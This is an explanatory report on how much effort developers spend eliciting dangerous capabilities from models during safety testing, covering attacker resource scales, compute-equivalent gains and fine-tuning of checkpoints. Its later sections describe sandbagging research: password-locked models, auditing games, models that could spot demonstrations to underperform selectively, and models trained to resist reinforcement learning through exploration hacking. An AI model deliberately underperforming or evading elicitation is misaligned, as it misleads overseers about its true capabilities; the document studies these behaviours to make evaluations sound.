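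In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer explains that the developer replaces the people it doesn't trust with a red team at least as dangerous as they are, which he calls a "bounding adversary". If the red team can't get the model to perform a dangerous task, the people it represents shouldn't be able to either. The result is an upper bound on what those people could achieve, but a lower bound on what more capable people could get the model to do.

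Whether the substitute is good enough depends on how its labour and skill compare with those of the attackers it represents. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled.

The machine learning research community is larger and more competent than the 100 contractors, and it keeps publishing better ways to fine-tune and scaffold models. An open-weight model could therefore become much more dangerous after the red team has finished. Clymer thinks a developer probably can't assemble a substitute for the whole community, so he proposes forecasting the improvements or monitoring them through repeated tests.

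With repeated testing, the developer treats the model and its surroundings as fixed between tests, then tests again as methods advance. The red team can read the same papers as the lone attackers, so it stays ahead of them as long as it keeps working. A test from January gives no bound on what an attacker can do with a method published in June. Clymer also limits the approach to models that stay secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result. After a theft or an open release, a new test can reveal the danger, but the developer can't remove it, so only forecasting, the other of his two remedies, can inform the decision in time.

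### A scale of attackers' resources

In 2024, RAND developed a scale for comparing attackers as part of a study on protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale's five categories of operational capacity (OC), each with an upper limit on people, time and money.

The last two columns below convert the scale into elicitation budgets, on the assumption that the whole operation works on elicitation. They use the invented example from the discussion of Microsoft's rule: a model that scores 20% after one engineer-week and gains six points with each doubling of effort. In these columns, "several days" means one working week, "several weeks" means four weeks, "several months" means four months and "years" means three years.

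| Category | People and time | Money | Person-weeks | Extrapolated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | 1 | 20% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | 4 | 32% |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months | $1 million | about 170 | 65% |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 5,200 | 94% |
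| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | about 156,000 | over 100% |

One good evaluator can match the first two categories within a month. OC3 is much harder to match. METR's example protocol uses a small team for about a month and a few million dollars, which is more money than an OC3 group has but much less labour. If the team has five people, it puts in about 22 person-weeks, an eighth of the OC3 total. On the invented curve, those three missing doublings of labour are worth 18 points. Clymer's 100 contractors would match OC3's labour in less than two weeks but would need a year to match OC4's.

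The impossible score for OC5 shows that a straight extrapolation is unreliable this far from the data. Evaluators can't realistically match a major state's effort either, and a state may have resources that can't be bought quickly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities and suggests compensating with sufficiently conservative capability thresholds. Even extensive testing can be inconclusive. Zhang reports that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

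RAND's figures need some adjustment before they can serve as elicitation budgets, because they describe operations to steal something, and the theft itself uses up people and money. If an OC3 group has only a quarter of its labour left for elicitation, its score on the invented curve falls from 65% to 53%. For states, the figures may instead be too low. RAND notes that a new operation costs a state much less than its full price, because the state has already built the tools and infrastructure. OC3 also includes insiders, who have far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate but may already have access to the model.

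RAND acknowledges that using a single scale is a simplification. Zhang rates actors separately on technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two of Zhang's invented profiles show why these separate ratings matter for a budget. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with less than $1,000 and up to six months. The other is a five-person criminal group with between $50,000 and $1 million but no more than a week. Working full time, the researcher has up to 26 person-weeks and the group has at most five. A test that simulates the researcher needs patient work by someone who knows biology, while one that simulates the group needs more compute and better tools, used quickly.

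Zhang proposes that evaluators write down the actor's profile before the test and choose elicitation methods to match it. For an actor with basic AI skills, they might try only prompts that get round the model's refusals. For an expert, they could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolds. If the actor already knows some of the steps in a task, the evaluators should give those steps to the model, so that it doesn't fail at something the actor wouldn't need help with.

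Past attacks are a poor guide to which actor's effort the test should match. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme, and a test budget based on the typical plot would have been too small to match that effort. It is safer to choose the most capable actor who could plausibly get the kind of access in question.

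### How far to trust a match

Evaluators inside a company have advantages that few attackers share. They can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, consult the engineers who trained it and use the company's computing cluster. An hour of their work may be worth many hours of an outsider's, so they don't need to match every person-week in RAND's table. But attackers have more time and can wait for someone else to publish a better method.

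Two RAND trials show how quickly a carefully matched test can go out of date. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned to study lower-skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. The tools gave no statistically significant benefit, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

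RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process hung. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, came out after the first trial had ended. The second trial also tested an agent working almost alone, whereas the first tested people with AI help. Still, the participants' difficulties in the first trial were no longer a good guide to what a novice could do. An evaluator who stands in for a novice should therefore match the novice's money and access but use the best agent the novice could buy.

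*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) aims for the score that a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It notes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear place to stop. Evaluators could deliberately exceed the actor's likely effort, after adjusting for quality, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources for improving safety. It leaves the right amount as an open question. The quality of the effort also matters. The paper cites a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. An evaluator who missed those techniques could match an attacker's hours and still get a far lower score.

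In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, UK AISI instead aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities and find the full range of what people could use them to do. This avoids having to guess who the attacker is, but the limit is hard to find. In 2026, UK AISI reported that raising the usual caps on agents' compute changes both the agents' measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance.

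The strength of DeepMind's objection to exceeding the attacker's effort depends on how much extra labour is needed. For OC1 and OC2 actors, doubling the effort adds at most four person-weeks, which is little work to guard against a technique that the evaluators might otherwise miss. For an OC3 group, it adds about 170 person-weeks. A developer that keeps control of its model would probably do better to save that labour for a later test, when new methods will be available, but one that plans to publish the weights has more reason to use it before release.

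## Estimating what each enhancement is worth in training compute

Evaluators who know whose effort they have to match must still choose which enhancements to work on. Benchmark scores are a poor guide because points can be harder to gain on one test than on another. If a calculator adds ten points on a maths test and a better prompt adds four points on a general knowledge test, the prompt may still be the bigger improvement. Davidson and colleagues therefore used the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to measure all the improvements in the same unit.

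Training compute is a convenient unit for a partly trained model because the remaining training can be measured in it too. With an enhancement that has a CEG of 5, the halfway checkpoint would perform on the relevant test like an unenhanced model trained with five times as much compute, or two and a half times the compute of the whole run. A developer who left that enhancement out of the test would miss a bigger improvement than the rest of training is likely to bring.

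### The definition and two ways to estimate it

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

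Each model should be compute-optimal, meaning that its developer split the compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance.

The third step is the hardest because a plain model rarely scores exactly the same as the enhanced one, so C′ has to be estimated from plain models that score somewhat higher or lower.

One method gives only a lower bound on the CEG. The evaluator looks for a small model with the enhancement that beats a larger model without it. If the larger model took ten times as much compute to train, the CEG is more than 10. This method needs just two scores and no assumption about how performance grows between the two models, but it can't show how far above 10 the CEG is. The bound can never exceed the ratio of the two models' training compute.

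The other method gives a point estimate. The evaluator fits a curve to the scores of plain models at three or more scales, giving performance P as a function f of compute. A plain model would need compute f⁻¹(P) to match the enhanced model's score, so the CEG is f⁻¹(P)/C. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so that multiplying compute by *k* adds *s* points, an enhancement that adds *g* points has a CEG of *k* to the power *g*/*s*.

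### Three worked estimates

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) tested the 100-answer verifier on mathematical word problems, using GPT-3 models of two sizes that they had fine-tuned on 7,500 such problems. The model with 6.7 billion parameters, using the verifier, beat the model with 175 billion parameters without it. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much. The CEG of verification on this test is therefore more than 26.

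Estimating the gain from process-based feedback requires the other method. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution, whereas earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This added about 8 percentage points on a maths benchmark. A model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute, and using the older kind of verifier, scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller model. Since 200 times the compute added 20 points, the 8-point gain was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

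That result depends heavily on the slope. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same improvement from feedback would have been worth 200^(8/10), or about 70, times the compute. Halving the slope squares the estimate. Davidson and colleagues had only two data points, so they couldn't check whether the line was straight.

The largest estimate in the survey comes from Minerva, a version of the PaLM language model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a hard mathematics benchmark, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion, so the fine-tuning was worth at least a 67-fold increase in training compute. A straight line fitted to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute put the gain at 1,700-fold, and at 1,200,000-fold when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues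 call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the line doesn't describe how PaLM improves.

Another reason to doubt the figure is that it implies voting alone multiplied the gain by about 700 (1,200,000 divided by 1,700). In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos estimate the CEG of voting at between 1.4 and 2 on five other benchmarks. Even in the Minerva data, adding voting to fine-tuning raised the fitted gain on GSM8K, an easier maths benchmark, only from 5 to 6.

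### What the gains cost

Davidson and colleagues found that the enhancements they surveyed typically had a CEG of between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. These 2023 figures are out of date, but they still show how gains and costs can differ.

| Enhancement | Estimated CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer, as a multiple of the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on a set of language tasks, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
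| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved | More than 22 on coding | about 0.04% | 1 |
| Instruction tuning with human feedback | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | 1 |
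| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, more than 67 on hard maths | about 10% | 1 |
| A verifier that rates 100 answers | More than 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based feedback for an existing verifier | About 8 on maths | about 0.001% | 1, on top of the verifier's own cost |
| LATS, the agent that searches through many routes | More than 10 on programming | none | about 80 |

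Suppose the halfway checkpoint has used $100 million of compute, and one run of the hacking test costs $500 without enhancements. Fine-tuning on coding puzzles would cost about $40,000, and training a verifier about $50,000. Their gains also look similar, at more than 22 and more than 26. But each run of the test costs $100,000 with the verifier, compared with $500 after the fine-tuning. After ten runs, the developer would have spent about $1.05 million on the verifier and $45,000 on the fine-tuning.

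A developer could use the table to choose an order:

- Instruction tuning comes first, at about $300,000, because the checkpoint writes commands that the testing program can't read. The figure of 3,900 is no reason to buy it. Davidson and colleagues regard that figure as too optimistic, since it measures the very thing that the training optimised.
- Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning come next. They need no training, and step-by-step reasoning would raise the cost of a run to only $5,000.
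- The coding puzzles follow. Their gain is on a skill close to hacking, and a computer can check the solutions without human help.
- Tree search and verification come late, perhaps on a sample of the tasks, because each run is so expensive.
- The cleaned papers would cost $10 million, so they are worth considering only if the dangerous capability depends on advanced mathematics or science.

Training with process-based feedback costs about $1,000, the least in the table, but the human marking would cost more than $55,000 at $50 an hour.

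An enhancement with a high CEG can greatly increase the compute needed to answer each question. The small GPT-3 model with a verifier needed one twenty-sixth of the larger model's training compute, but it used about 200 times its own normal compute on each question, nearly eight times what the larger model used. The increase was even larger for AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. Its 300-million-parameter version beat the 9-billion-parameter version when the small one generated a million candidate programs per problem and the large one only a thousand. The large model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the extra candidates had a CEG of more than 100. But generating a thousand times as many programs with a model about one thirtieth of the size takes roughly 33 times as much compute.

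Davidson and colleagues point out that one-time costs matter more to someone who wants to demonstrate a capability, while inference costs matter more to someone who serves many users. Dangerous-capability tests mostly serve the first purpose. If the $100,000 run covers 100 tasks, verification costs $1,000 per task, which an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to pay. The cost is a reason to try cheaper enhancements first, but not to leave verification out of the test.

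### Why a large gain may be misleading

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought prompting, is the clearest case of an estimate that shrank. The figure of more than 9 came from PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, both of which Google trained on 780 billion tokens. For the larger model, that is about 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. The larger model was therefore weaker than it should have been for its training compute, which made it too easy for the smaller model to match it with chain-of-thought prompting.

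Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate in an appendix with models they expected to be less undertrained. The CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. These benchmarks also involved less mathematics, so better training may not account for the whole difference. Lifland and colleagues summarised the later results as about 1.5 on several tasks and chose 3 as a compromise between the two sets of figures. The difference between 1.5 and 9 is large for a developer deciding whether the prompt is worth ten times the compute per answer.

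The appendix also reports an eighth result, a CEG of 0.05 on a benchmark called AQuA. Step-by-step reasoning improved the larger model's AQuA score by more than 10 points, yet a CEG of 0.05, taken literally, means it made the model much worse. This happened because the larger model scored below the smaller one without it, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to less compute.

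The CEG of a given improvement is also larger when extra training does less for the plain model. If extra training doesn't help at all, no amount of compute is enough to match the improvement, and the CEG is infinite or undefined. A huge CEG may therefore only mean that scale doesn't help on that test. This is especially likely on tests of dangerous capabilities, which are often so hard that plain checkpoints of every size score close to zero.

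Published results also tend to favour the technique. Researchers may pick benchmarks on which their method does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with bigger models if it makes the method look good. The spread within single techniques shows how much the choice matters:

- Toolformer had a CEG of more than 20 on factual knowledge and maths. It showed no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translator.
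- A method that let models look up similar passages of text had a CEG of 43 on one collection of text and almost no effect on two others.
- When Lifland and colleagues counted results for putting solved examples in the prompt, they found two CEGs above 200 and six between 1 and 2.

Someone testing for hacking ability should therefore give little weight to a gain on a test of general knowledge, however large it is.

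The plain model's score can also be uncertain. The CEG of more than 10 for LATS comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, on which GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Lifland and colleagues list four published HumanEval scores for plain GPT-4: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, comfortably above the first three and just below the fourth. The tenfold difference in training compute between the two models is an outside estimate, because the exact figures aren't public. The amount of compute LATS uses is also in doubt. After checking with its creators, Lifland and colleagues put it at about 168 times the usual compute per answer, twice the figure in the table.

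### Scaffolds that have no compute-equivalent gain

A model can write the short programs in HumanEval without a scaffold. Most agent tasks require one, because without it a model can't open a web page, run a command or save a file, no matter how much compute went into training it. In the hacking exercise, the plain model would therefore score zero at every scale, so there is no C′ and the scaffold's CEG is undefined. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many of the scaffolds they reviewed.

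One scaffold can also be compared with another. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several pieces of information, GPT-3.5 scored 32 with a simple scaffold called ReAct and 71 with LATS, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4, trained with an estimated ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompting. That gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the scaling line is again drawn through only two models. If GPT-4 had taken 20 times the compute of GPT-3.5, the same scores would give a CEG of about 2,400.

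For scaffolds, reporting the rise in the score itself, along with its cost, is more informative. Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommend this for other enhancements too. They see some value in the CEG for small changes to a given model, but consider it hard to interpret over long periods, when the models, training methods and enhancements have all changed. But without the CEG, the evaluator must again compare points on different tests. A developer can use the CEG to shortlist techniques from published results, then choose among them by measuring how many points each adds on the test that matters.

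### Reasoning training and other estimates since 2023

Since the survey, developers have begun training models to reason step by step instead of prompting them to do so. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, after fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning and then improving that reasoning with reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated what this training was worth.

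Researchers at Epoch AI used a version of the point estimate. They fitted an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line to the scores of earlier GPT models, because benchmark scores level off near the top and bottom. They then used the curve to estimate the compute at which a conventional model would match o1, and divided it by the training compute of GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the CEG was about 9. A similar comparison between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave results between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

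A figure of 10 is in line with the survey, but the compute requirements are different. Epoch AI thought that the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the conventional ones. If the true figure was close to 20%, the extra training used far more compute than most enhancements in the table. Answering also took more compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many.

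Because users can switch off extended thinking in the Claude models, the gain could also be roughly split between the training and the longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so if the total CEG is 10, each is worth a factor of about 3.2. An evaluator who fine-tunes a checkpoint to reason but gives it few thinking tokens could therefore get a CEG of only about 3.2 instead of 10.

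Epoch AI stresses that these estimates are uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows for sure which base model each reasoning model came from, some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and there were only a few models to fit a curve to. The curve also includes conventional models that had benefited from better pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

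The gain also varied with the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on a set of competition maths problems as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing showed very little. One likely reason is that a computer can check a maths answer, which makes it easier to reward good reasoning during training. A hacking exercise with a hidden file is also easy to check. Advice on a laboratory procedure is harder to check, so a developer shouldn't assume that reasoning training will add as much there.

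### How gains change as models grow

A CEG measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. The best measurements of this come from changes to pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the avoidable error for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Its CEG was 7.9 at a modest level of performance, 29 at a better one, and about 77 at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

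Most of the other changes they tested, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding word order, were each worth less than a factor of 2 and showed little sign of growing with scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) described a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale had a combined CEG of about 3.5 on a small model, while published estimates for the Transformer at large scale ranged from 10 to 50. Some techniques made small models worse.

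Extrapolating such a trend is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the algorithmic improvements they considered gave a combined factor of 3,360 by 2023, relative to an LSTM. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed to a measured result, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

They also showed that the choice of baseline can change the apparent rate of progress. For a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, the CEG grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. The baseline matters for post-training enhancements too. The gain of more than 22 from self-written coding puzzles is relative to a model with no fine-tuning for coding, and Davidson and colleagues expected a smaller improvement over a stronger baseline. An estimate is useful to a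 developer only if its baseline resembles the developer's checkpoint.

Neither set of experiments covers fine-tuning, reasoning training or scaffolds, so the figures can't be carried over to them. The evidence on those is more limited and mixed. In the 2023 survey, step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. But Lifland and colleagues mention OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had.

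*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that how an enhancement's gain changes with scale can depend on how testers score attempts. The experiments covered a thousandfold range of pretraining compute and used puzzles solved by a sequence of moves. Fine-tuning on the solutions alone raised the success rate on a single attempt at every scale. When the model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, the gain shrank as the models grew. Fine-tuning on solutions with written-out reasoning did better on that measure, especially on the harder puzzles. A developer who measured only single attempts would have missed this difference, which would benefit an attacker who can retry.

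### Measuring a gain on the checkpoint itself

Developers can avoid many of these problems by running their own experiments. Davidson and colleagues recommend comparing models from one family, all trained compute-optimally, on benchmarks chosen in advance. Developers often already have suitable small models, since they train them to plan large training runs.

Suppose that two small models, trained with a hundredth and a tenth of the checkpoint's compute, score 10% and 18% on a programming test that needs no scaffold, and the plain checkpoint scores 26%. Each tenfold increase in compute has added 8 points. If fine-tuning raises the checkpoint's score to 34%, it has added as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, so the CEG is 10. But if the test has only 100 tasks, chance could easily account for 4 points in either direction. The CEG would be about 3 if the true gain were 4 points, and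 about 32 if it were 12. The developer should report that range or use more tasks.

This calculation also extends the line beyond the largest plain model, where there are no scores to check it against. To stay within the data, the developer can fine-tune the smaller model and see whether it matches the plain checkpoint. This test is closer to a second definition of the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, which shifts the whole curve to the left. That reduction equals the C′/C of the original definition if the enhancement is worth the same factor at every scale, but differs from it if the factor changes with scale.

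In the example, fine-tuning might lift the smaller model only from 18% to 22%, which is half of the 8-point gap between it and the plain checkpoint. The CEG at that scale is therefore about 3, compared with 10 at the checkpoint's own scale. The relevant figure for a decision about the checkpoint is 10, because the decision depends on what that model could do with the enhancement. The lower figure suggests that the technique becomes more effective as the model grows. If so, the developer should apply it again to the finished model, because adding the checkpoint's 8-point gain to the finished model's plain score could underestimate its enhanced score.

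## How much fine-tuning to give a checkpoint

A few hundred well-chosen examples might be enough to stop the halfway checkpoint from writing unreadable commands. Giving it all the post-training the developer plans for the finished model could cost tens of millions of dollars. The right amount depends on whether the checkpoint already has the ability in question and on how much training the finished model will get.

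### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 and then tried to improve it further. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including solving programming puzzles, fixing broken servers and answering questions that required web research. The tasks were moderately easy for agents of the time and were not designed to test dangerous abilities. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

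| Model | Agent | Success rate, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 | Simple scaffold, with a demonstration in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's best agent | 38% ± 6 |

METR's best agent had extra tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step it generated eight possible actions and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings. These additions produced a gain of 8 points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 added to METR's best agent.

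The first competent tuning therefore mattered most, so a developer with limited time should train a raw checkpoint to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before paying anyone to refine a scaffold. But the experiment doesn't show that light tuning is enough, because the 30% reflects everything OpenAI had done to GPT-4 by June 2023. METR didn't estimate what that work cost.

METR gave several reasons why its figures might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, and it kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at least once. Its staff also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so more work might have raised the 5%.

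The figures could also be too low. OpenAI had probably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, so there may be more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised training without access to the weights. METR also didn't train the agent to imitate human demonstrations. Its 8-point gain is therefore weak evidence that a competently tuned model would gain little from further enhancement.

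### How few examples can unlock a hidden ability

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has or teach one it lacks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that bringing out an existing ability may take very little data and compute, so people with few resources could do it.

To measure how little fine-tuning is enough, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They tried to recover the good answers without using the password, and compared the results with the models' score with the password.

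Most of the locked models had 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

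They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration but a computer can check an answer. In one version, the model produced 640 answers and trained on the best 64 in each of 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

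*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a similar exercise by UK AISI. A red team fine-tuned five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team had to identify which ones did. After 160 person-hours without training the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train on up to 16 demonstrations per test, it got two right.

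Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming. The blue team still struggled to identify those models because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. This is much less of a problem for an elicitation budget, because a tester who wants an accurate score doesn't need to know whether the model was underperforming deliberately or just needed more training.

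The demonstrations have to come from the same kind of task as the test. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was already doing its best had no effect on the tasks where it wasn't, and neither did training it to stop refusing requests. Greenblatt and colleagues found that 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, but they had locked all of those areas, and demonstrations from areas they hadn't locked did little. For a hacking test, a developer should buy demonstrations of hacking tasks and keep the test's own tasks out of the training data.

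These small numbers are close to a best case. Researchers usually lock a model with a short round of fine-tuning, which another short round can undo. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked very small models from the start of their training, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on a model that is trivial to unlock mostly shows that the lock was weak.

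Researchers have therefore looked for locks that fine-tuning can't remove so easily. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues also studied how to elicit hidden abilities from locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes experiments on a "circuit-broken" model, whose internal processing changes along with its answers when the password is missing.

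The halfway checkpoint differs from all these models because nobody has trained it to perform well. It may have gained a lot of knowledge about computer security from pretraining but not been trained to plan a fifty-step attack. A few demonstrations could fix the format of its commands, but teaching it to plan may take much more training.

### Using fine-tuning to look ahead

Fine-tuning can also help a developer predict what the model will be able to do later in its training. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then start to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes this improvement begin in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it begins in even weaker ones.

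They described a model's score with the formula

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls as training continues. B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. The starting point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

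The team fine-tuned several checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then estimated when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning by setting D to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Tests of the method used checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with versions that had 7 and 13 billion. The method could predict where performance would start to improve, provided the later model had used no more than a certain multiple of the checkpoint's compute. That limit was 4.3 times for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a common-sense test. A finished model has used twice the compute of its halfway checkpoint, so a forecast made at that checkpoint is within the limit for the first three tasks and just outside it for the common-sense test.

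Such a forecast takes many small fine-tuning runs rather than one large one. The most useful runs often had only a few hundred examples. The method assumes that the loss means the same thing throughout training, so it could fail if the developer changes the training data in the second half, as the Olmo team did in midtraining.

Dangerous agent tasks are a harder case because they combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may be less effective on such tasks. They did try the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model (70 billion parameters) scored close to zero. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this with.

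### When fine-tuning fails

Extra data can't make up for poor demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it did better than the weaker model but often remained far below its own true ability, however many examples they used. They noted that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of the model.

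Human demonstrations can also be the wrong ones for a model to copy. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research gives the example of AI agents that checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did on a set of research tasks. An agent trained to work like the humans might do worse than one that follows its own approach. People can partly compensate by taking more time, such as a week to demonstrate something the model does in five minutes.

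Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally. If all the halfway checkpoint's attempts fail, it gets no reward and learns nothing. A developer can often avoid this by starting with supervised training on mediocre demonstrations. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, that combination often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

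A model that deliberately withholds effort is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on one of the test tasks, the training never corrects it. Clymer also describes a problem with demonstrations. A model may be able to recognise text that it didn't write, so it could imitate the demonstrations well during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers in the test. One remedy is to insert human writing into the model's answers at irregular points, so that it can't tell where to make an effort.

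A model could also resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to do this. The models resisted attempts to elicit biosecurity and AI research skills while performing normally on related tasks. Because the researchers trained the resistance in, their result shows that it is possible but not how often it arises naturally. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about avoiding rewarded actions when the models know enough about their training.

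Demonstrations and reinforcement learning fail for different reasons, so a budget should cover both. If a model learns quickly from demonstrations but hardly improves under reinforcement learning, or the reverse, the developer has a reason to investigate before accepting the lower score.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

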